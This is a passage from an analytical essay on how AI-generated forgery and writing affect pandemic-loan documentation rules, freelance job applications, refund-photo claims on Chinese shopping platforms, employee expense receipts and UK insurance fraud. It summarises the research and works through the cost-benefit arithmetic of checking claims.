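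Aman-Rana and colleagues compared firms that had borrowed more than $150,000 in the first phase, and so would probably face the rule, with firms that had borrowed less. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra improvement among the larger borrowers is the effect of the rule. The researchers looked for firms that received several loans in one phase and for loans above the legal maximum, which was about $30,000 per employee for most firms and which a lender could have checked with simple arithmetic.

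The rule reduced the probability of an overpayment by 0.5 percentage points and of multiple loans by 0.2 points. Both reductions are large given how rare these irregularities were, since only about 1 percent of first-phase loans exceeded the maximum. The rule reduced overpayments by an average of $3,551 per firm, or $744 million across the 209,482 larger borrowers. Aman-Rana and colleagues estimate that applying it in the first phase as well would have raised the total saving to $1.5 billion.

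The researchers regard the estimated saving of $744 million as a minimum, because their measures miss subtler fraud. But the estimate could also be too high, because the maximum loan fell from $10 million in the first phase to $2 million in the second, which would have reduced big overpayments even without a documentation requirement. Comparing only firms that had borrowed between $100,000 and $200,000 avoids this problem, and the effects among those firms were smaller but in the same direction. The $744 million is about 1 percent of the $64 billion in suspicious loans, many of which were far too small for the rule to apply.

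Some firms avoided the rule by asking for less. The second phase had a sharp spike in loans at and just below $150,000 that the first did not. Aman-Rana and colleagues call firms "bunchers" if they borrowed more than $150,000 in the first phase and between $136,000 and $150,000 in the second. Firms with an overpayment in the first phase were about 2.5 times as likely to bunch as other firms. Bunching was rare even among the overpaid firms, at under 2 percent, and the difference for firms with multiple loans was too imprecise to count as evidence.

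The rule does not seem to have driven honest firms away. About 90 percent of the larger borrowers without irregularities asked for more than $150,000 again. Firms with irregularities didn't leave the programme either, but they cut their requests. Part of that cut may have come from correcting honest mistakes, since a firm that had received too much by accident would ask for less the next time. Such mistakes would not explain why so many loans were just below the threshold.

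### Forging work or legal risk

Aman-Rana and colleagues built a model to explain why the rule deterred cheats. In the model, sending documents takes every firm a little time and effort, but raises the expected punishment only for cheats. If only the time and effort mattered, honest and dishonest firms would have been about equally likely to limit their loans to $150,000. The researchers concluded that the rule worked mainly through fear of punishment, because firms with past irregularities limited their loans more often.

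The model leaves out the work of forging. A firm whose sales fell can copy a tax return from its files, while a firm whose sales rose has to make a false one. That work, like the legal risk, falls only on cheats. In the notation of the dinner example, the rule may have raised c, pF or both, and any of these would produce the same bunching.

The sums involved suggest that legal risk deterred firms more than the work of forging did. A firm that wanted $170,000 but settled for $150,000 to avoid sending a document would have given up $20,000, far more than it would have cost to alter a bank statement, even in 2021. Griffin and colleagues collected posts that were already offering false statements and invoices for sale. If the owner regarded a conviction as a $1 million loss, a two-percentage-point rise in its probability would have been enough to justify the smaller loan. Moral discomfort may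 also have mattered, since altering a bank statement can feel worse than ticking a box. But for a firm that cut its request by only $1,000, the work of forging could explain the choice by itself.

A false document also makes a fraud case easier to prove. An owner who signed an inaccurate statement can blame confusing rules, but that is a poor explanation for an altered tax return. The firms just below the threshold still had to keep proof of their losses, so their choice makes sense mainly if they thought nobody would ask for it.

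Generative AI removes most of the work of forging a document and perhaps some of the discomfort, but the forgery stays in the lender's files, where an investigator can compare it with other records years later. In September 2026 the SBA and the IRS announced such a comparison, according to the Moorefield Examiner's *SBA Referral Leads IRS to Investigate Tax Liabilities* (2026). The IRS compared the tax information that borrowers had given the SBA with its own records and found discrepancies on loans worth about $100 billion. Some of the discrepancies may be errors, but a more convincing fake tax return would not have hidden any of them.

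Protection against forgery depends on which documents the institution accepts. The 2021 rule let a firm choose between tax returns, bank statements and its own quarterly accounts. The IRS can check a tax return and a bank can confirm its statements, but there may be no independent record to check a firm's own accounts against, so a cheat with an image generator would choose those. Aman-Rana and colleagues wrote that fake documents should be "difficult to create and/or easy to detect". A programme that can no longer rely on fakes being difficult to create has to make sure they are easy to detect.

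Detection must also be frequent enough that people expect it. The SBA didn't need to check many documents in 2021, because the rule was new and borrowers could only guess how closely it would look. In April 2026 the SBA (2026) sent 562,000 suspected fraudulent loans for debt collection and said its inspector general had previously investigated fewer than 1,000 of the borrowers. The announcement is a partisan attack on the previous administration, but if the figure is right, borrowers in another such programme would have much less reason to stop at $150,000.

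## Job applications on Freelancer.com

The pandemic loan programme lost billions because many people lied and few lenders checked. Evidence can also lose its value when hardly anyone lies, if its readers stop trusting it. Researchers have measured this on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers hire strangers for short digital jobs. Its records cover millions of applications from before and after AI could write them.

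Using AI to write a cover letter is not forgery if the letter describes the worker's real career, and Freelancer.com even provides its own writing tool. Inventing past clients is lying with or without AI. But AI removed the effort of writing, which employers had been using to judge applicants.

### Effort as a signal

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is economists' standard account of how effort can inform employers about ability they cannot observe. An action works as a signal only if it is easier for some people than for others. Likewise, a document can screen out liars because it is harder for them to produce than for honest people.

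In a textbook example, Macmillan's *Figure 16.3 Education as a Signal on the Job Market*, a year of college costs highly productive workers $25,000 and less productive workers $50,000. Four years of college bring a wage premium of $125,000. Highly productive workers spend $100,000 and gain a net $25,000. Less productive workers would spend $200,000, so they don't enrol. Employers can therefore infer productivity from the degree even if college teaches nothing useful for the job. If a year cost everyone $25,000, everyone would enrol, and employers could no longer use the degree to tell the two groups apart.

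A proposal on Freelancer.com was a signal that took far less effort to produce. Before ChatGPT, workers applied on average about a minute and a half after opening a job post. In that time, someone who understood the task could write a few specific sentences about it, while someone who didn't could only paste in a standard letter.

### What employers paid for a tailored proposal

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Workers applied by naming a price and writing a short proposal.

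To measure how well a proposal fitted the job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model rate it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and four concerned general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific criteria counted double, but they scored zero if the worker had sent almost the same text to another employer. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's ratings were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' ratings were to each other.

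Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Between late March and July 2024, it was equivalent to a $14.85 cut. Scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the value of a single point fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3.

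The average tailoring score of proposals rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and proposals written with the platform's tool averaged 11.9. Scores also varied more than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they had less reason to care. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals, and hired workers with more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, a hired worker's score had no detectable relation to the rating. Time spent on the application still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers cannot see how long a worker spent.

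AI could also have weakened the link by helping weaker programmers finish jobs they would once have failed. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that AI may have changed the work as well as the applications, so their before-and-after comparison cannot show that the whole decline came from applications becoming easier to write.

### The launch of the writing tool

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a cover letter from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million bids for jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after it. They measured how well each letter was tailored by how closely its wording matched the job post, giving more weight to unusual words.

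After the launch, workers used the tool for 16.8 percent of all letters, and sent more than three quarters of those within a minute of clicking on it. Access to the tool made letters more tailored, especially among workers who had previously written generic ones. It also raised the chance of a callback (the employer opening a private conversation) by 5.2 percent. Cui and colleagues call this result suggestive. It depends on the assumption that callbacks for workers with and without access would have changed in the same way without the tool, and the gain could disappear if that assumption is even slightly wrong.

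The effect on employers' judgement is clearer. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51.8 percent, starting in the first month, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the platform before the launch discounted tailoring by about half, compared with a little over a quarter for those who had not. Experienced employers may have noticed the change sooner because they knew what applications used to look like.

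The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 69.8 percent for letters written with the tool and by 35.8 percent for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without it probably came from ChatGPT, which can't be checked in the platform's records. But employers couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart either, so tailoring a letter by hand helped a worker less because other people had stopped making that effort.

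Employers turned instead to work histories. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, strengthened by 22 percent. Client reviews are harder to produce with a chatbot than cover letters are, but new workers have no reviews. In the coding jobs that Galdin and Silbert studied, 84 percent of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never been hired on the platform.

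### Who loses when letters stop counting

To estimate who would lose if employers could learn nothing from proposals, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. They inferred how much employers valued each worker's ability and the lowest price each worker could afford to accept, then simulated the same market without informative proposals.

In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so many could not make up for the lost signal by cutting their price. Those in the top fifth for both ability and cost did worst, with a 24 percent lower chance of being hired. Other information employers could see, such as reputation and country, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that proposals had revealed. The work histories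 that employers now rely on may therefore be a poor substitute for proposals.

Employers lost almost nothing, because they hired weaker workers but paid about 5 percent less. They have little reason to repair the system, since most of the loss falls on applicants they never hire.

The simulation probably overstates the harm so far. In 2024 employers still gave proposals some weight, and they can find other ways to judge applicants. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled and completed during the five months after the launch. Able applicants could still have lost work, because these totals could stay level while different people were hired. Even in the simulation, the share of jobs filled fell by only 1.5 percent.

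On Freelancer.com, the applicants with the most to lose had done nothing wrong, and catching liars would not help them. This failure differs from the one in the loan programme, where dishonest applicants took money and better checks would have stopped many of them.

### Harder work before the signal empties

*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) presents a model in which cheap imitation can make the ablest people work harder. Workers can either do the work that employers judge them by or buy AI output that looks the same. At middling prices, people of moderate ability buy some of what they submit. This raises the standard that the ablest must reach to stand out, so the ablest buy little or nothing and work harder than they did before AI. Below a certain price, even the ablest would rather buy the extra output than produce it, and nobody works harder than before.

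A variation on the college example shows why. Suppose employers can require any number of years of college and still pay the $125,000 premium. If a year costs less productive workers $50,000 and highly productive workers $25,000, a requirement of just over two and a half years deters the less productive and costs the highly productive about $62,500. If a cheap substitute lowers the cost for the less productive to $30,000 a year, employers must require more than four years, which costs the highly productive about $104,000. If the cost for the less productive falls to $25,000, a year costs both groups the same, and no requirement can separate them.

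In the main equilibrium of Cetemen and Ozdenoren's full model, however, abler workers still submit more than others at every price of AI, so employers can still rank them. When AI is very cheap, nobody makes any effort and the ranking depends on how much AI workers buy. Submissions stop revealing ability only when workers of different ability submit the same thing. This can happen if there is a limit on how much anyone can submit, because cheap AI lets everyone reach it. Cover letters seem to have such a limit, since a letter that already addresses every point in a short job post can hardly be more tailored.

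The Freelancer.com data show no sign that able workers went through a period of working harder on applications. The average time per application fell from about 1.5 minutes to 1.1. Workers who had written more tailored letters before the tool's launch did spend longer editing its drafts, but half of them still averaged less than a minute. Writing became so much easier so quickly that the market may have skipped the middle stage.

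The decline could still reinforce itself. Once employers discount letters, careful writing helps applicants less, so more workers use the button, and letters become a worse guide to ability. This resembles the social interaction in the worked model, except that workers influence one another through employers' distrust and never need to meet. But the evidence does not show a sudden collapse. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, a proposal scoring three points higher raised the chance of being hired by 30 to 40 percent. The advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10 percent after the platform launched its tool. The decline followed the drop in the effort of writing so closely that feedback is not needed to explain it.

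### Claims for money

People who check receipts and damage photographs have the same problem as people who read cover letters. If they cannot tell which items AI produced, they distrust the genuine ones too. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, volunteers judged about half of the real receipts to be fake. Honest claimants then come under suspicion because of other people's forgeries, and may even be tempted to have software make a more convincing copy of a real receipt.

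The work histories that clients turned to resemble third-party information from an employer or a bank, since earlier clients wrote the reviews and the platform stored them. A claims office that stops trusting photographs will probably rely more on such records. This favours people who already have them over new customers or people who pay in cash.

But an office can check whether a claim for money is true, for example by finding out whether a dinner took place, whereas nobody can check whether a worker meant the enthusiasm in a proposal. The threat of a penalty can therefore still deter false claims when forging costs nothing, as long as the office checks often enough.

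Institutions that pay claims also have less freedom than employers. An employer who distrusts every cover letter can hire whoever looks best on other grounds. An insurer or benefit office owes money to everyone who is entitled to it, so distrusting all photographs would lead it to refuse valid claims. It also gets nothing in return for paying a false claim, while an employer who picks a weaker worker usually pays less and still gets some work done. Insurers and benefit offices therefore have a stronger motive to respond to forgery, and a greater risk of penalizing honest claimants when they do.

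One remedy is to ask for evidence that AI cannot produce. In Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses supervised work trials, which able workers can complete more easily. It assumes a limit on how much of this evidence each applicant can supply, such as a maximum length for the trial. The equivalent for an insurer is sending an inspector to look at the car, and the inspector has limited time for each one.

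Asking for more documents is easier for the office but can make matters worse. Suppose the accounts office stops trusting receipts for the $40 dinner and also wants a signed note from the restaurant. Getting the note takes an honest employee half an hour, worth $20, while a forger can make one for $1. A second such request would take another $20 of the honest employee's time, leaving no reason to file the claim, while the forger could meet it for another dollar and still be reimbursed.

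## Refund photos in Chinese online shops and employees' receipts

Many institutions pay small claims based on one picture, because asking for more documents isn't worth the effort. Online shops refund buyers who send a photo of damaged goods, and employers reimburse staff who send a photo of a receipt. If easier forgery causes a jump in cheating anywhere, it should happen early here, because decisions are quick and hardly anyone looks beyond the picture.

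### Refunds without returns

Buyers on Chinese platforms such as Taobao, Douyin and Pinduoduo usually pay the platform, not the merchant, so the platform can refund them. Under a "refund-only" policy, the buyer gets a refund and keeps the goods, which saves the cost of shipping back things that nobody could resell, such as bruised fruit. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* how software approves requests that meet certain criteria, such as a price below a threshold or particular words in the complaint. A Taobao after-sales worker told them that refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (a little under $3) generally go straight through. Amazon, eBay and Walmart also let some buyers keep goods after a refund.

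Platforms largely set the refund rules, but merchants usually bear the loss. Chinese media reported in April 2025 that Pinduoduo, Taobao and other large platforms would leave refund-only decisions on delivered goods to merchants. Merchants in the study still said platforms overruled them, although some may have been recalling older cases.

### Where fraud enters

Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang from the one in the receipt study) interviewed 29 people for about 48 minutes each. Seventeen had worked for merchants, selling anything from fruit to furniture, and 13 for platforms, with one person in both groups. The researchers asked about disputes in which the interviewees suspected that AI had been used, and sorted the frauds they described into four stages of a sale.

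Organised groups open accounts with phone numbers bought on the grey market. They order enough to earn a bulk discount, then get refunds on most of the order before the goods ship and keep a few items at the discounted price. AI helps them invent account histories that look human.

During a dispute, buyers send false evidence of a defect. Participants had seen photos with mould added to durians, cracks added to shoes, and phone cases made to look snapped in half. One buyer had used the same picture to claim from four shops, and others forged chat messages in which the merchant agreed to a refund. Some buyers still damage the goods by hand, for example by ripping a hole in a garment.

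When buyers return goods, platforms sometimes refund them before the merchant has opened the parcel. A buyer can send back a counterfeit, or ask the courier to turn the parcel around after the refund arrives.

Some buyers also pressure merchants in messages by threatening to post a manipulated picture with a bad review. Others collect a payment through a private chat and then claim a second refund on the platform.

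Much refund abuse doesn't require AI. Swapping a returned item or threatening a bad review works as well as it did ten years ago. AI mainly affects the photos customers submit as evidence. A merchant who sells men's clothing and fresh food said that more people now make false claims because anyone can create a fake photo by typing an instruction.

### How merchants check a photograph

Merchants rely heavily on their knowledge of their products to spot forged photos. A toy seller doubted that a plastic phone case would snap neatly down the middle, and a clothing seller rejected a claim about a detached zip because the zip was sewn into the garment. A platform worker noticed that the cracks in an eggshell were too regular. Staff also zoom in on the edges of an image, look for an earlier copy online, read the file's metadata and ask colleagues. One merchant's software mainly detects watermarks,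 so it finds nothing if the buyer has removed them.

Participants also ask for more pictures from other angles, or a video, because a forger then has to keep several images consistent. Several said that cheats usually fail at this or refuse. But the study did not check whether these judgements were right. Merchants cannot count the fakes that fooled them, and they may have mistaken some honest complaints for fraud.

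Checking a refund claim often isn't worth the trouble. A fruit seller who earns about 1 yuan on an order said that reporting a single buyer to the market regulator would take labour worth far more than that. Twelve of the 17 merchants said that proving their case takes too much effort compared with the little a buyer has to do. Eleven described trying to avoid bad reviews and platform penalties, and one said that a bad review costs more than the profit on several sales. Platform staff also have little reason to investigate. One worker could lose a bonus for responding slowly, and another said there was no reward for catching a fraud.

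These interviews show how the fraud works, but not how common it is. Zhang and colleagues did not interview buyers or measure claims. They cite a news report that about half of merchants' appeals concern improper refunds, and a survey in which 57 percent of merchants worldwide reported more refund abuse than a year earlier. Neither figure shows how common the fraud is, because appeals include only refunds that merchants dispute and the survey also covers abuse without AI. Clark (2026) reported in *AI Food Fraud* that restaurants in Britain also face more fake complaints with AI-made pictures.

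### When checking pays

Suppose a shop receives refund claims for 40 yuan each, and an employee can establish the truth of any claim in 15 yuan's worth of time. If s is the share of claims that are forged, checking every claim costs 15 yuan per claim and saves 40s on average. It pays only when

40s > 15, or s > 37.5 percent.

Checking 200 claims costs the shop 3,000 yuan. If 20 are forged, the checks save it 800 yuan in refunds, so it would do better to pay every claim. The checks break even at 75 forgeries.

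Only a small share of buyers need to cheat to reach the threshold, because most buyers have nothing to complain about. Suppose the shop sells 10,000 items, 200 arrive damaged, and all 200 buyers claim refunds. If 120 satisfied buyers, or 1.2 percent of them, also submit forged claims, 37.5 percent of all claims are forged.

Below that point, a shop that counts only the money each check recovers pays every claim, so a buyer who cheats runs no risk. Anyone whose forging cost is below 40 yuan gains by forging. Cheating can therefore spread for some time without a response from the shop, as fast as buyers learn that it doesn't check.

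Above the threshold, the shop starts checking and forgery becomes unprofitable. As cheats give up, the forged share falls, and the shop is tempted to stop checking again. This makes a sudden jump in cheating less likely, because more cheating raises each cheat's risk instead of lowering it. The forged share would tend to stay near 37.5 percent of claims, filed by a small minority of buyers, instead of rising as cheating spread to everybody.

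This brake can fail in two ways. The shop may not have enough staff to check more claims, which leads to enforcement congestion. Or whoever decides on refunds may not be the one who pays for them, as when a platform orders refunds at the merchant's expense. The platform then loses little as forged claims multiply, so it has less reason to tighten the rules.

The break-even point also rises when checks are less reliable. If a 15-yuan check catches only 60 percent of forgeries, it saves an average of 24 yuan per forged claim, so checking every claim pays for itself only when more than 62.5 percent are forged. Accounting for the annoyance to honest buyers would raise the break-even point further.

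Random checks can be much cheaper if the shop penalizes the cheats it catches. Suppose forging costs 1 yuan and a cheat who is caught loses privileges worth 100 yuan, such as fast refunds. Forging stops paying once the shop checks about 28 percent of claims. For the 200 honest claims, that means 56 checks costing 840 yuan, as much as 21 false refunds. Without a penalty, the shop would have to check 97.5 percent of claims to have the same effect.

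A merchant who sells bags and bedding told Zhang and colleagues that buyers who submit fake pictures risk nothing, because they keep the item even if they lose the dispute. Even a small penalty would therefore deter them much more. The platform can impose one more easily than a single shop can, but it has to keep checking pictures after forgeries become rare, when nearly every check seems wasted.

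### Receipts counted by software firms

Employers face the same problem with small expense claims, and expense-software firms have published counts of the fakes they find. In AppZen's latest figures, 70.8 percent of fake receipts were made with AI. PYMNTS reports that AppZen found 1,471 AI-made receipts, submitted by 745 employees at 174 companies and claiming $148,143 in total. If the percentage and the count cover the same period, AppZen found about 2,080 fake receipts in all, some 600 of them made without AI.

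That averages about two AI-made receipts and $200 per employee, but a few employees submitted far more. According to Treasury News Network, one employee submitted 45 fakes of just under $50 each, and the largest total for one person was $12,900. At one very large company, 41 percent of offenders did it more than once.

AI-made fakes average about $100, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates. AppZen's co-founder says that employees deliberately keep them small to stay under automatic approval limits. Lower forging costs would also produce smaller fakes even if employees weren't trying to avoid review. In the dinner example, where the risk of being caught is 5 percent and the penalty feels like $200, a fake that costs $25 to make is unprofitable for any claim below about $37. If the fake costs $1, that threshold falls to about $12. Gaetano (2026) notes in *Use of AI receipts in expense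 fraud soars* that people used to rely on specialised templates from dubious websites, and a free image tool makes it worthwhile to fake claims that were once too small.

Other firms' figures are less specific. ICAEW repeats a report that the fintech company Ramp flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days, but fraudulent invoices aren't necessarily made with AI, and most invoices come from suppliers, not employees.

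The employee survey that Atomik Research conducted for the expense-software firm Emburse gives a much larger figure. In May 2026, 40 percent of 1,000 American professionals admitted to having made a fake receipt with AI, including those who only replaced a lost one (Emburse, *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense*, 2026). The British figure was 29 percent (Emburse, *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI to Generate*, 2026).

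These percentages are hard to reconcile with AppZen's count. If the 174 companies had only 1,000 employees each, and 19 percent of those employees had invented a purchase with AI, as in the American survey, there would be about 33,000 forgers. AppZen found 745. The survey figure includes anyone who has ever done it, and AppZen surely misses some fakes, but a gap that wide suggests the survey overstates the problem. Nearly one in ten respondents also said they had built their own AI tool for faking receipts, which is hard to believe of professional employees in general.

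Among the survey's American respondents, 27 percent admitted to passing off personal purchases as business expenses because of their finances, 3 points more than in a similar survey in January 2024. The earlier survey used a different polling firm and a slightly different group of workers, and the change is within the margin of error. Still, the small change fits the idea that AI has changed how people cheat on expenses much more than how many of them do it.

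AppZen and Emburse both sell expense-control software, and AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* is a sales page as well as a description of the problem. The companies' figures may be accurate, but both have an interest in publishing the alarming ones.

### Fraud examiners' cases

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), is the closest thing to an independent count of expense fraud. It analyses 2,402 cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Expense reimbursement was involved in 306 of them, or 13 percent, with a median loss of $36,000. The report covers only cases serious enough to reach an investigator, so its figures are of little use for judging minor, occasional fraud, such as a false claim for a dinner.

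Of all the cases, 39 percent involved newly created false paper documents and 28 percent newly created false electronic ones. ACFE's list of concealment methods doesn't separate documents made with AI. The data also end in September 2025, when AI accounted for about 14 percent of the fakes AppZen found. The typical expense scheme lasted 18 months before discovery, so an employee who began using an image generator in March 2025 would typically be discovered in September 2026, a year after the data end.

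Expense fraud could reinforce itself by reducing tips from employees. In ACFE's data, tips led to the discovery of 43 percent of all frauds, and 55 percent of those tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed about a quarter of cases. Employees who forge receipts have good reason not to report anyone else. If forging became common in an office, each forger's risk of being caught would fall even if the accounts department checked as carefully as before.

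Testing for this would require knowing who worked with whom. The 745 employees in AppZen's data average about four per company, and the published totals don't show whether those four shared an office. Paetzold and Winner were able to follow Austrian commuters as they changed firms, and an expense-software firm could follow employees as they changed departments.

### Returns, live video and buyer histories

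Buyers gain little from forging a photograph if they have to return the goods. An honest buyer with a broken phone case loses only time and postage, because the case is already worthless, while a cheat has to give up a working one. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that buyers they suspect of cheating often turn down a return or exchange and insist on money.

The cost of postage limits this remedy. If sending back and inspecting a 40-yuan item costs 15 yuan, returns are no cheaper than the checks in the example. Rotten fruit is not worth sending back at all. Returns protect the merchant only if the platform waits for the inspection before it pays the refund.

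Live video makes forgery harder, but merchants said that most buyers decline to film themselves opening a parcel. A refusal is weak evidence of fraud, since an honest buyer may already have thrown the mouldy durian away. Zhang and colleagues also note that fraudsters can replace a phone's live camera feed with prepared footage. A shop that requires video will therefore deny refunds to some honest buyers and still grant them to some determined fraudsters.

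Platforms already collect buyer histories, and using them costs almost nothing. The histories help against people who claim repeatedly, but one merchant said that platforms directly approve the first few requests from a normal account, so someone with several accounts can get a few easy refunds on each. A merchant sees only purchases from its own shop, and 10 of the 29 participants thought that privacy rules were an obstacle to a database shared between platforms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms exchange coded fingerprints of images instead of personal data. This would catch one photo used in four shops, but not a new photo generated for each shop.

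They also propose putting a unique code in each parcel for the buyer to include in the photograph. This would tie the picture to a particular order, but it would not prove the damage, because a buyer could photograph the real item with its code and use software to add a crack.

### Card records and fixed allowances

For expenses, the strongest remedy is a company card whose transactions go straight from the bank to the employer. The employer can then see that an invented dinner has no matching payment, or that a dinner with a $90 receipt cost only $40. The card also prevents some wrongful refusals, because an employee who loses a receipt still has a record of the payment and doesn't need to fake a replacement. Requiring more paperwork would do less, since Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* warns that AI can produce a long paper trail for an invented supplier.

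A card record shows how much was spent and where, but usually not what was bought or why. An employee can take a friend to dinner on the company card and call the friend a client. ACFE classes this fraud as a mischaracterised expense, and it can be done with a genuine receipt. Cards may therefore stop invented and inflated claims but not the personal purchases that 27 percent of Emburse's American respondents admitted to.

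Cards may also weaken a motive for cheating, since employees who don't have to cover work expenses themselves have one less grievance. Of the respondents who had passed off personal purchases as work expenses, 51 percent said that slow reimbursement had cost them bank fees or card interest. Emburse recommends faster payment and virtual cards, which it has a commercial interest in promoting.

A fixed daily allowance makes receipts unnecessary, so there is nothing to forge. The employer loses some money because people who spend less keep the difference. If honest dinners average $34 and handling each receipt costs $5, the employer pays $3,900 for 100 dinners with receipts and $4,000 with a $40 allowance. Each invented dinner adds $45 under the receipt system, so the allowance is cheaper once there are three invented dinners for every 100 real ones. An allowance that doesn't vary by place shortchanges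 honest employees sent to expensive cities.

The claim then depends on how many days the employee was away. Some employees will overstate the number, as Austrian commuters overstated their distance from work. But the employer can check the dates against flight and hotel bookings, as long as it gets those from the travel agency rather than the employee.

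## Insurance claims in the United Kingdom

An insurance claim is usually worth far more than a refund for a phone case or a dinner, so insurers can afford to investigate more claims. They still settle many on photographs, repair invoices and medical reports that the claimant submits. The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, began publishing the number of false claims its members catch long before generative AI existed. No other system that relies on submitted evidence has such a long public record of detected fraud.

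### Detected fraud since 2007

Each total in the table and its change come from the ABI's first announcement of that total. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the other columns or from the next year's percentages.

| Year | False claims detected | Change | Value | Change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | ≈92,000 | – | ≈£560m | – | ≈£6,100 |
| 2008 | 107,200 | +17% | £730m | +30% | ≈£6,800 |
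| 2013 | ≈119,000 | – | ≈£1.28bn | – | ≈£10,700 |
| 2014 | 130,000 | +9% | £1.32bn | +3% | ≈£10,200 |
| 2015 | over 130,000 | +6% | – | – | – |
| 2016 | ≈123,000 | – | ≈£1.3bn | – | ≈£10,500 |
| 2017 | 113,000 | −8% | £1.3bn | +1% | ≈£11,500 |
| 2018 | ≈102,000 | – | £1.2bn | slight fall | £12,000 |
| 2019 | 107,000 | +5% | £1.2bn | −2% | £11,400 |
| 2020 | 96,000 | −10% | £1.1bn | ≈−5% | £12,000 |
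| 2021 | 89,000 | −5% | £1.1bn | −2% | £12,300 |
| 2022 | 72,600 | −19% | £1.1bn | −4% | £15,000 |
| 2023 | 84,400 | +16% | £1.1bn | +4% | £13,000 |
| 2024 | 98,400 | +12% | £1.16bn | +2% | ≈£11,800 |
| 2025 | 93,900 | −2.7% | £1.34bn | +14% | £14,300 |

The ABI revises its totals, so the first figure published for one year is a poor baseline for the next. ABI's *Industry Detects £1 bn in fraudulent claims amid crackdown on insurance fraud* put the number of fraudulent claims detected in 2023 at 84,400, which the ABI raised to 88,100 a year later. The latest release, published in Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*, reports a 2.7 percent fall in number for 2025, which implies a revised 2024 figure of about 96,500. It also raises the 2024 value to £1.18 billion. Comparing the first announcements for 2024 and 2025 would instead give a 4.6 percent fall in number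 and a 15.5 percent rise in value. The ABI has also lowered the average for 2022, the highest on record, from £15,000 to £14,600.

### The number of false claims

The number of detected false claims has not jumped. Insurance Journal (2015) reported 130,000 for 2014. The ABI later seems to have revised that down to about 123,000, since Professional Security describes a total near 130,000 for 2015 as a 6 percent rise. Even compared with the lower figure, insurers caught about a quarter fewer false claims in 2025. Law Gazette reported 55,000 detected cases in 2008 for home insurance, where a claimant can often prove a loss with a photograph and a receipt. In 2025 insurers detected 17,700 across all property insurance, although the two categories may not match exactly.

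Some of the decline in detected fraud happened because people made fewer claims of any kind. The number of detected frauds fell in 2020 mainly because people made fewer motor claims (Sims, *Average for fraudulent insurance claims rises to £12,000” reports ABI*), while the detection rate, meaning detected fraud as a share of all claims, rose (Gangcuangco, *New general insurance fraud figures released*). By 2021 the number was the lowest since 2007 (Brazier, *Insurance fraud valuations rise despite fall in volumes*). ABI's *Conning big* attributes the steep fall in 2022 mostly to a new government portal for minor injury claims, which reduced the number of small injury claims, both honest and dishonest.

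The number rose by about a quarter from 2022 to 2025, based on compounding the changes in the table. That only brought it back to roughly its 2020 level, and most of the increase came in 2023 and 2024, before the best image generators appeared.

Detected fraud also rises when insurers look harder. In 2015 they caught 36 percent more dishonest liability claims, such as invented slips and trips, which the ABI attributed to the industry's focus on them. Insurance Times' *Record fraud figures show success of insurance industry detection, prosecution* quotes an estimate that insurers were spending £200 million a year on preventing and detecting fraud. By 2018 the ABI put the figure at about £250 million, according to Insurance Business' *Revealed*. More recently, *How Zurich is detecting 20% more claims fraud* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Zurich detected about 20 percent more motor and casualty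 fraud after installing a new analytics system. If every insurer had done the same in one year, the national total could have risen by a similar amount even if no more people had cheated.

### The value of false claims

The value of detected fraud rose 14 percent in 2025, the largest rise in the table since 2008. The total was only slightly above the £1.32 billion of 2014, and consumer prices have risen by more than a third since then. After adjusting for inflation, insurers detected about a quarter less fraud by value in 2025 than in 2014.

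Inflation explains little of the rise within 2025, when prices rose by only a few percent. Of the extra £160 million, about £7 million came from property insurance, £1 million from travel insurance and, based on the first figure for 2024, roughly £50 million from motor insurance. That leaves about £100 million from other types of cover, including liability for injuries at work or on somebody's premises. Aviva, one of the largest British insurers, similarly reported that the value of its detected liability fraud rose by 32 percent while the number of cases barely changed, because claimants exaggerated lost earnings, rehabilitation costs and injuries.

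Image generators are of limited use for exaggerating an injury, but text generators can help with the paperwork. Insurance Post's *Zurich and HF expose fraud involving 2,600 fake medical reports* (December 2026) reported that Zurich and the law firm HF had uncovered up to 2,600 fake reports. Zurich counted 4,359 false claims in a whole year, so one investigation of this size could increase an insurer's total by more than half if each report supported a separate claim. A sudden rise in the number of false claims can therefore come from one organised scheme, with no change in how ordinary customers behave.

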